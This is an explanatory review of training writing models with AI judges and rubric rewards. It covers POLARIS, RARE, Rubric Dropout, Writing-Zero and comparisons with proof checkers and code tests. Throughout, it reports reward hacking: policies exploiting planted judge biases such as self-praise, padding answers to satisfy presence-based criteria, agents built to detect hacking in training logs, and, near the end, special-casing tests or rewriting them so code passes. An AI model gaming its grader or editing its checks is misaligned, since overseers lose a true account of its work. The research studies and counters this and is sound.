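Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers, and compute how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

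gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. A gap of −0.3 means a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it.

In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Using the gap to decide when to stop had a modest benefit. Across three policy sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the training judge's score peaked left the panel's score 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points below its peak, compared with at most 0.13 when using the gap.

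These experiments also suggest a simple baseline, which is to put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt. With the medical rubric in the prompt, the panel scored the untrained model's answers 0.75 out of 1. Without it, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. A developer with one general rubric for all stories should at least test this baseline.

But the gap measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, but the panel still considered the resulting policy's answers worse overall.

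### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared that policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
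| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger training judge reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell less than half as much with gpt-oss-120b as with GPT-4o-mini. Even in science, where the stronger judge did best, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

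The prompt for judging without the rubric still guided the judges. It included a direct question about padding and an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The reversal therefore shows that the rubric left out things this prompt mentioned, but not what the judges would prefer without guidance. No people compared the answers, and each training setup was run only once.

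The effect was much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Of the pairs where both the rubric and the other prompt gave a clear winner, the rubric favored the trained policy and the other prompt favored the original in 33.0%, compared with 70.4% on the first set of questions. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. A typical one was "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Criteria that required the absence of errors or other faults made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

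Longer answers also met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53 within prompts), but length was unrelated to the absence of faults. This evidence is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to test whether the imbalance caused the decline. They used HealthBench's rubrics, which are more balanced, only to grade the policy.

The imbalance arises partly because a prompt usually indicates what should appear in the response. If it specifies a storm, a letter and no rescue, a rubric writer can turn each into a criterion. There are far more possible faults, and many depend on the policy. Before training starts, nobody knows whether it will learn to add an epilogue, give every character a dead brother or have the wind whisper on each page. Faults are also harder to check. A judge can confirm that a story contains a letter by finding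 one passage, but must read the whole story to confirm that no scene is unnecessary.

The same imbalance could easily occur in a story rubric, since criteria such as sensory detail and character development also measure whether something is present. But the harm would more likely be padding, contradictions and overexplained themes, because an invented story can't get medical facts wrong.

### How a policy finds a judge's bias

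In an ordinary run, a judge may have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's rubric score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 if the response contains the planted feature

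Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either instruction following or health questions, with one planted feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a fixed format. Hacking began when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably so rare that the policy had little chance to discover the bonus, because GRPO can reinforce a feature only if some drafts contain it.

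To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to compute an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful responses / odds of the feature in unsuccessful ones

If 10 of 100 successful responses and 20 of 100 unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the odds are 10/90 and 20/80, and the odds ratio is about 0.44.

| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
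|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking tended to begin earlier when the feature was more common in good responses. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces everything in a good response, including the feature. If the feature appears mainly in bad responses, the ordinary score counteracts the bonus. But with only six runs, the pattern could partly reflect how often each feature appeared at the start.

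By this account, a story-writing policy would exploit a judge's bias toward sensory detail sooner than a bias toward self-praise, because many good stories already contain sensory detail. Exploiting the bias toward sensory detail would also be harder to notice.

Once hacking had begun, every feature spread quickly except the fixed format. The model produced that format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread noticeably faster.

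Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on WritingBench, although none had trained on creative writing. The starting model scored 4.5. Training on instruction following without a planted bias left it at 4.4, while the three hacked policies scored 3.9 to 4.0. After training on health questions, the score was 4.1 without a planted bias and 3.3 with the self-praise bonus. Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, where the policy that learned to praise itself during instruction following scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias.

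Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and searches for the step where that shortcut took hold. The agent never receives the ordinary score separately from the bonus. The better of two versions found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the step was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

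### Hiding criteria at random

A policy may exploit a criterion that earns it credit at every step. To make that credit unreliable, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random selection of criteria, typically 30% to 50%, each time it scores a group of drafts. It scores every draft in the group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra judge calls.

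Suppose one draft leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points spread evenly over four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points. But the lead that depends on one criterion vanishes half the time, while the broader lead vanishes only one time in 16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

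The experiments trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on separate benchmarks. Hiding half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria lowered the score slightly.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could identify the best checkpoint would gain little from dropout.

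The medical gains may also be noise. Most setups had only one run, but Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3-point gain in the main results comes from the better run. The science gains are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes and at both settings.

Hiding one criterion does little if another rewards the same thing. When two criteria duplicate each other, 50% dropout hides both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together. For stories, it could hide "Show, Don't Tell" and "Atmosphere & Sensory Detail" at the same time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, although the 2.8 again depends on which of the repeated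 runs one chooses.

None of the experiments used creative writing. The test benchmarks also used rubrics, so the results mainly show that dropout reduced undeserved credit. Dropout can't penalize faults that aren't in the rubric.

### Replacing criteria that every draft meets

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, did test their repair on creative writing, in the form of video scripts. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, starts with a separate rubric for each prompt and updates it during training:

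1. The policy writes eight scripts, and the judge scores each criterion.
2. If all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, it no longer affects GRPO's advantages and becomes eligible for replacement.
3. GPT-5.4 looks for differences between the scripts that the remaining criteria miss, and writes up to three new criteria.
4. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria. The policy trains on the revised scores, and the new rubric stays in place for the prompt's next appearance.

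In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the prompt required. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script scored zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Another explained the earlier clues and kept full marks.

Tian and colleagues compared criteria that reward a merit with criteria that penalize a fault found in the current scripts. GPT-5.4 graded the final policies on twelve fixed measures:

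| Training of the 4-billion-parameter policy | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 71.98 |
| Replacements that target merits | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements that target faults | 75.80 |

The trained scores are each averaged over four runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. The advantage of targeting faults also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The rubric writer can look for faults in the drafts the policy has just written, so nobody has to predict every fault in advance.

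GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the results, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-5.4's particular preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the fault-targeting method, and so did five computer science PhD students, who compared 60 pairs without knowing which method produced each script. Their majority votes favored fault-targeting in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in nine. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives fault-targeting a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students weren't professional screenwriters, and they didn't compare fault-targeting with merit-targeting.

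The grading scale may also favor scripts that follow the prompt closely. The trained small model scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 67.43 overall and only 36.92 for covering the requirements of the 2D animation prompts.

The gains were much smaller on WritingBench, where a separately trained policy scored 8.34 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for a fixed rubric and 8.22 with no training. Each method had one run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

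Tian and colleagues checked whether the policy still met the criteria it was no longer scored on. On new scripts at the end of training, it earned an average of 95.7% of the marks for those criteria. Some of the new criteria also stopped distinguishing between scripts. Of the 846 that had initially separated the scripts and later reappeared unchanged, 24.5% were ones on which all eight new scripts earned full marks. The method can replace these criteria again, and the whole process increased model calls by only 7.8%.

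Replacing saturated criteria should also remove some misplaced credit, because a criterion becomes eligible for replacement when a trick fools the judge in all eight drafts. One that works in only five drafts would still earn reward.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. They have one model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the judge gives it full marks, a second model, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the answer has a serious defect. A third then revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the changes. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

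In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of chatbot answers with a known preference. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The average number of criteria barely changed on one of the benchmarks, so the gain there didn't come from longer rubrics.

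Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on general chat prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On one benchmark, it raised the smallest policy's length-controlled win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubric. For the newest policy, RubricArmor led by only 0.3 points on the same measure. No human readers took part, and none of the tests focused on creative writing. The researchers also didn't track training scores against a reference judge, so their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect.

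The method would probably work less well on stories. A model can confirm that Paris isn't in Asia, but deciding whether the line about the keeper's brother seriously harms the story takes taste. The model that checks for defects also has instructions not to reject valid alternatives, so it could reasonably accept the line as the writer's choice. And because it examines one answer at a time before training begins, it can't detect that the policy will later give every keeper a lost brother.

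## Writing models trained with AI judges

Developers of finished writing models combine a judge with a starting model, training stories and several mechanical checks, and they rarely test each choice separately. How much their results show also depends on whether the training judge, another model or people graded the writing. People usually graded the fewest stories.

### How POLARIS trains on long stories

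In *POLARIS*, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write long stories. They bought 100 short-story anthologies and took 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words from them. For each story, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a prompt that could have produced it. The same model then served as the training judge.

Its rubric has six merits, such as narrative arc, character depth and voice, and ten faults, such as incoherence, over-explanation and predictability:

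score = merits − faults + bonus − extra penalty

The merits add up to at most 100 points and the faults to at most 151. A bonus and an extra penalty, each worth up to 8 points, cover anything the list misses. Faults therefore carry more weight than merits, unlike in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

The researchers found some of the faults, including stock phrases and formulaic plots, by comparing AI stories with human ones. They added a penalty for overwrought language after models optimized for the merits wrote purple prose.

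Another addition to the training program adjusts the reward for length, because a short draft has fewer sentences in which the judge can find faults and could get an inflated score. The program multiplies the reward by the square root of the ratio of the draft's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. A draft half as long as requested keeps 71% of its reward. Separate penalties apply to drafts that are repetitive, empty or far from the requested length.

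The most unusual part of the method is human-reference injection, which puts the human story that the prompt came from into each GRPO group alongside five drafts by the policy. The judge scores all six, but the program calculates the mean and standard deviation from the five drafts alone. It then multiplies the human story's advantage by a weight that rises to 0.4 over the first 15 steps.

Suppose the drafts receive rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the human story receives 0.65. The drafts' mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.063, so the best draft's advantage is 1.58. The human story's advantage would be 3.95, but the weight reduces it to 1.58, so the update reinforces the human story as strongly as the best draft. If the drafts nearly tie, the standard deviation shrinks and the human story dominates the update, so the policy can still learn from it.

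Because this is partly imitation, the researchers also trained one model only to imitate the human stories and another with GRPO but no human stories. GPT-5.4 graded all of them with the training rubric:

| Model | Average score, all lengths | Average score, requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Imitation only | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
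| POLARIS-9B | 52.1 | 44.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the judge's scores. The human stories added little except at lengths well beyond anything in the training data, and even that difference is uncertain because each method was run only once. Training on the human stories also led POLARIS-9B to memorize some of them. Given a training example's planning notes and the first words of its story, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6–7% of cases, though it never did so from the prompt alone.

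Training took 48 hours on four GPUs. The computing cost about $400 and the judge about $60, for a total of just under $500.

### Who graded POLARIS-9B

POLARIS-9B ranked third of 14 models on EQ-Bench Creative, a creative-writing benchmark, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On new prompts from the anthologies, it ranked fourth of 15, behind the same two models and the human stories. But Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored every training draft, also made the pairwise comparisons used for both rankings.

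The researchers argue that self-preference can't explain the result, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below POLARIS-9B's. This doesn't settle the matter, since POLARIS-9B had been trained for 160 steps to write stories more like those Gemini 3 Flash rewards. When GPT-5.4 graded stories for the same benchmark one at a time, POLARIS-9B came seventh, behind both Gemini models and two Gemma models. The change of judge may not account for the whole drop, because grading stories differs from comparing them, and only 0.6 points separated fifth place from seventh.

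To check the rankings, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5, from a third company, repeat the comparisons for five of the models. It also placed POLARIS-9B second, after GPT-5.4. However, its ratings imply smaller leads than the training judge's do, and two human raters gave POLARIS-9B smaller leads still:

| Who compared the writing | POLARIS-9B's win rate against the starting model | POLARIS-9B's win rate against Qwen3.5-27B |
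|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge | 86% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80% | 61% |
| Two people | 67.5% | 51.2% |

The first two rows give expected win rates calculated from the published Elo ratings. The human figures count ties as half a win and have 95% confidence intervals of 55.0% to 80.0% and 41.2% to 61.2%. People clearly preferred POLARIS-9B to the model it started from, but had no clear preference between it and a model three times its size from the same family.

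The two raters, who had experience in copyediting or freelance writing, graded 60 texts without knowing which model had written each one. There was one text from each of the three models for each of 20 prompts, and the researchers used the overall grades to determine wins. The raters differed by an average of 1.13 points on a scale of 1 to 5, and such noise pulls win rates towards 50%. Some of the prompts also came from a second benchmark, and the set included requests for a wedding speech and for background on a supermarket's software. The table therefore doesn't prove that POLARIS-9B learned preferences specific to Gemini 3 Flash, but the training judge's ratings were a poor guide to how these two raters compared it with the larger model.

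This small study cost $750, more than training the model did.

The raters liked POLARIS-9B's distinctive voice and its attention to the prompt, but they found its language heavy and full of jargon and noticed contradictory details. GPT-5.4's grades on another benchmark, EQ-Bench Longform, also suggest heavy language. On a scale where 20 is worst, the model's score for purple prose fell only from 15.5 to 14.5 during training, while its score for weak dialogue fell from 11.8 to 5.5. GPT-5.4's own stories scored 6.8 for purple prose. The penalty may have stopped the prose from becoming even more ornate, but its effect is unknown without a matched run that left it out.

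A heavier penalty for metaphor could inflate the scores of weak stories that avoid it. The standard formula for EQ-Bench Longform counts forced poetry and metaphor five times as heavily as other faults. Under that formula, the imitation-only model scored 41.9, above the starting model's 32.2 and close to POLARIS-9B's 45.7. Its stories had almost no plot or character, but also almost no metaphors. The researchers instead weighted all faults equally, which gave the imitation-only model 26.0, the starting model 42.6 and POLARIS-9B 59.8.

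### A policy's own draft as the reference

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained a reward model that compares two texts, then used it to train Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The reward model writes principles suited to the request, then critiques both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The team worked mainly with Chinese writing.

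For each prompt, the program picks one of the policy's drafts at random as the reference and compares the others with it. A draft gets 1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and these numbers replace GRPO's advantages. A group of 16 drafts needs about 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The reference improves along with the policy, so it doesn't become too easy to beat.

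The drawback is that a draft's reward depends on which reference is drawn. A middling lighthouse story gets 1 against a weak reference and −1 against a strong one. If the reference is so good or so bad that the results are lopsided, the program discards the prompt. In a group of 16, it keeps the prompt only if between 4 and 12 drafts beat the reference.

Jia and colleagues also trained the same starting model with GRPO and a scalar reward model, and the responses degenerated into gibberish. Yet this policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than Writing-Zero (8.29), DeepSeek-R1 (8.55) or any other model they tested. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences for the team's own test prompts, gave the scalar-trained policy 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84. WritingBench is a standard test for this kind of model, and this result is a good reason not to rely on a high score unless someone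 has also read the responses.

Before its text degenerated, the policy trained with the scalar reward had also begun adding explanations of how well its responses met the request. These explanations averaged 22% of response length, compared with about 4% for Writing-Zero.

The scalar model had been more accurate on fixed texts, choosing the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs of creative and cultural writing, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise model. As in some of the controlled experiments, the policy trained with the more accurate judge was worse. But the two runs used different training algorithms as well as different judges, so either difference could have caused the collapse.

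In the main comparison, human evaluators graded Writing-R1, a related model that started from one already fine-tuned on examples, rather than Writing-Zero itself. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times, and called the other 106 a tie. Against a scalar-trained version of the same model, Writing-R1 had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. These results confirm that training helped, but are only weak evidence that the pairwise method was better.

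### Screenwriters' preferences

*Rewarding Creativity*, from another Alibaba team, provides stronger human evidence for a judge that reasons. The policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, continued stories from a summary of the plot so far, an outline and character profiles. The team trained the judge on more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared, plus other pairs on which several strong models agreed. Like Jia and colleagues, the team used a random draft from each group as the reference.

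On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a scalar reward model built on the same base model.

Human annotators then compared finished stories for 300 prompts. They preferred the trained policy to its fine-tuned starting point in 72.4% of comparisons and to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1%. They also preferred the policy trained with the reasoning judge in 62.7% of comparisons with a policy trained the same way but rewarded by the scalar model. This last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the judge's contribution better than Jia and colleagues' experiment did.

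However, the reasoning judge was compared with a weak scalar model, which agreed with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Fein and colleagues' scalar model reached 78% on Reddit stories. The result shows that a fairly accurate reasoning judge works better than a scalar judge with very low accuracy, but a scalar judge with 68% accuracy might have done just as well.

### A prompted judge against a trained reward model

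*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu et al., 2025) compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings, such as messages for the Spring Festival. The first used a reward model trained on about 7,900 AI-labeled preferences. To produce a label, one agent argued for a greeting and another against it, a third reached a verdict, and a fourth checked the reasoning. The second used a prompted judge that returned 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. The researchers improved the judge's prompt by having another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognize as bad.

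Human evaluators graded the results on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. The table shows the share of greetings they rated acceptable:

| Training | Greetings for common occasions | Greetings for other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the prompted judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
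| Prompted judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The human ratings don't support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that training with the prompted judge produces clearly better writing. The prompted judge's best result was higher than the reward model's by 0.4 points on common occasions and 1.2 points on the others. But when both runs started from the fine-tuned model, the one trained with the reward model scored slightly higher.

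The prompted judge's main advantage was that it worked without fine-tuning, whereas training with the reward model alone failed to converge. It also needed no preference dataset to train a separate model.

A yes/no reward may suit greetings better than stories. If 95% of greetings pass and the verdicts are independent, all eight drafts in a group will pass about two-thirds of the time, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. This matters little if the goal is an acceptable greeting, but a developer who wants an excellent story needs a judge that distinguishes between acceptable drafts.

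### LongWriter-Zero and conflicting later tests

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. It used three rewards: one for length, one for writing quality from a scalar reward model, and one for format, which also penalized repetition. It calculated an advantage from each reward and averaged the three. A draft with advantages of 1 for length, 1 for format and −1 for writing quality averages 0.33, so training reinforces it despite the poor writing.

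On Arena-Write, a test of 100 writing requests, the model reached an Elo rating of about 1,200 when training required it to plan before writing and about 700 when it answered directly. Further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly books, reports and papers, raised the rating to about 1,400. But the judge for this test was Qwen2.5-72B, and Wu and colleagues had also built their writing reward model on it, so the judge and the reward model may well have shared preferences.

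Later tests of the finished model gave conflicting results. In *POLARIS*, it ranked last of 15 on anthology prompts and scored −27.1 on the story rubric. It wrote around 10,000 words whatever length was requested, with a median of 10,990 words for prompts that asked for 2,000 to 3,000. On average, 58% of the lines in a story exactly repeated earlier lines.

*Writer-R1* reports much better results for the same model. The model scored 0.802 out of 1 on WritingBench, the highest among the earlier specialized writing models it was compared with. Four human experts gave it 0.684, compared with 0.592 for Qwen3-8B, so human ratings also support the favorable result.

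The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. The repetition was far milder on WritingBench, where the outputs averaged about 3,000 words or less, than on the anthology prompts. The anthology results are more relevant to a developer choosing a model for short stories, and the other results are more relevant to one who needs business reports.

### Writer-R1 and rubrics in the prompt

The main idea of *Writer-R1*, from Renmin University of China, is a way to produce rubrics. For each request, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, and describes what a draft must do to earn each score. The same model wrote the example responses for fine-tuning and judged the drafts during reinforcement learning.

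The policy also sees the rubric before it writes. When a user asks for a story, a second small model first produces criteria for that request and adds them to the prompt. This makes it hard to tell what the reward contributed, but the team's results for the 4-billion-parameter policy on WritingBench give some indication:

| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 |
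| Fine-tuning with mined rubrics | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuning with mined rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Reinforcement learning supplied 0.047 of the total gain of 0.182. When the model wrote each rubric in a single step, the final score was 0.766, so the extra steps seem worthwhile. The comparison leaves out one baseline that needs little compute, the untrained policy with a mined rubric in its prompt.

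A 4-billion-parameter model outscoring the far larger Kimi K2, at 0.859, would be remarkable if WritingBench were a reliable measure, but the human check matters more here. The four experts, who didn't know which model had written each response, gave the untrained model an average score of 0.546 and the trained one 0.708. However, they used the same criteria and scale as the AI judges, so their scores measure how well the responses met those criteria, not which ones they would choose to read.

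### Loss of variety

None of these grades measures mode collapse. One rater in the *POLARIS* study gave a wedding speech full marks overall but commented that the speeches were "generic when viewed side by side".

Besides counting repeated lines, a developer can sample 50 stories for one prompt and count the distinct openings, names and endings, or measure the stories' average similarity. The same counts across different prompts show which habits the policy repeats whatever the prompt. Checks for repetition within a single story miss repetition between stories. The repetition penalty in *POLARIS*, for example, looks for repeated lines and four-word sequences within one draft, so a hundred stories with the same first line would each pass.

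A penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this narrowing but doesn't remove the cause. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy satisfies:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the starting model opens half its lighthouse stories with a storm and half with a letter, and the judge scores the storm stories 0.80 and the letter stories 0.75. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the storm's share rises to 73%. With β at 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. Without a penalty, it rises to 100%, so the policy stops writing the letter opening even though it scores only 0.05 lower.

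*POLARIS* and *LongWriter-Zero* describe training without this penalty, which is common because the penalty also slows improvement. *POLARIS* also used no bonus for varied word choices. Stories by 431 human authors might have counteracted some of the narrowing, but the headline results don't measure variety.

A diversity term rewards a draft for differing from the other drafts. Suppose three drafts end at dawn and score 7.0, while a fourth ends in the middle of the storm and scores 6.8. GRPO gives the first three advantages of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so training discourages the unusual ending. Adding a bonus of 0.3 to the fourth draft's score changes its advantage to 1.73 and the others' to −0.58, so training encourages the unusual ending instead.

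The same bonus would also reinforce a draft that is unusual only because it is incoherent, so a developer might award it only to drafts above a minimum score. Because the bonus compares drafts for a single prompt, the policy could also earn it by reusing the same four endings for every prompt. DivPO, a 2025 method that *POLARIS* cites, builds diversity into preference training, but *POLARIS* doesn't test whether DivPO would have improved the stories.

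### What laboratories disclose

Academic papers on training writing models state the rewards they use. Companies publish much less about how they train general-purpose models to write, and what they do publish usually covers all open-ended tasks together.

According to Moonshot AI's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, the model judges its own responses on tasks without checkable answers by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. The core criteria cover clarity and relevance, engaging conversation, and objectivity. Two further rules forbid opening with praise for the user or the question and explaining why the response is good. Jia and colleagues saw the same habit of self-justification in their scalar-trained policy. Moonshot also keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that do have checkable answers, hoping to improve its more subjective judgements.

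The report acknowledges that the rubric, which discourages hedging and favors direct answers, may reward responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. In fiction, the same preference could lower the score of a story whose narrator doubts what she saw, although the report doesn't test this. Most of the published criteria concern conversation, and the rule against flattery, for example, doesn't help a judge assess plot.

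Kimi K2 had the highest WritingBench score of the general-purpose models compared in *Writer-R1*, but this isn't evidence that its rubric made it a better writer, because K2 also differs from the other models in size, training data and much else. Outsiders who try to infer a laboratory's rewards from its models' prose have a similar problem, since these other factors could also have shaped the prose. Moonshot has disclosed K2's rubric, but any link between AI judges and GPT-5's style is conjecture. To show whether a reward affects the quality of a model's fiction, a laboratory would have to train versions with and without it, have readers judge their stories, and publish the comparison.

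## Writing compared with mathematics, code, medicine and research

Developers use much the same training loop for proofs, software, medical answers and research plans as they do for stories, but they check each kind of output differently. Comparing these checks helps to separate the problems that any imperfect reward causes from those specific to writing.

### Proof checkers and test suites

A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. It accepts a step only if fixed rules derive that step from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted. It rejects a proof with any gap, however persuasive the rest is. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

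In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

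With a check this reliable, a system can fail thousands of times without anyone having to read the failures. A developer could also generate ten thousand lighthouse stories, but a judge would have to pick the best one. The more stories there are, the more likely the judge is to pick one it overrates.

Much mathematics training uses a weaker check that looks only at the final answer. Models have become very good at such problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. But a lucky guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human feedback, AI feedback and mechanical checks all have this weakness, because each reduces a complicated goal to a simple score and so gives the same score to outputs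 of different quality.

Code is usually checked with tests. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an open Nvidia model to make changes that experts had requested in real software projects. Some hidden tests failed on the original code and had to pass after the change. Others already passed and had to keep passing, so that the model couldn't add a feature by breaking an old one. The model earned the reward only if every test passed. Training raised the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

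### Hacking a verifiable reward

Suppose the tests for a word-counting program use three sentences of 5, 9 and 12 words. A program that recognizes those sentences and returns 5, 9 and 12 will pass without counting anything. This trick is called special-casing. If a model can edit the project's files, it may also be able to rewrite the tests. Hiding the tests makes both tricks harder, but a program that passes can still fail in situations the tests don't cover.

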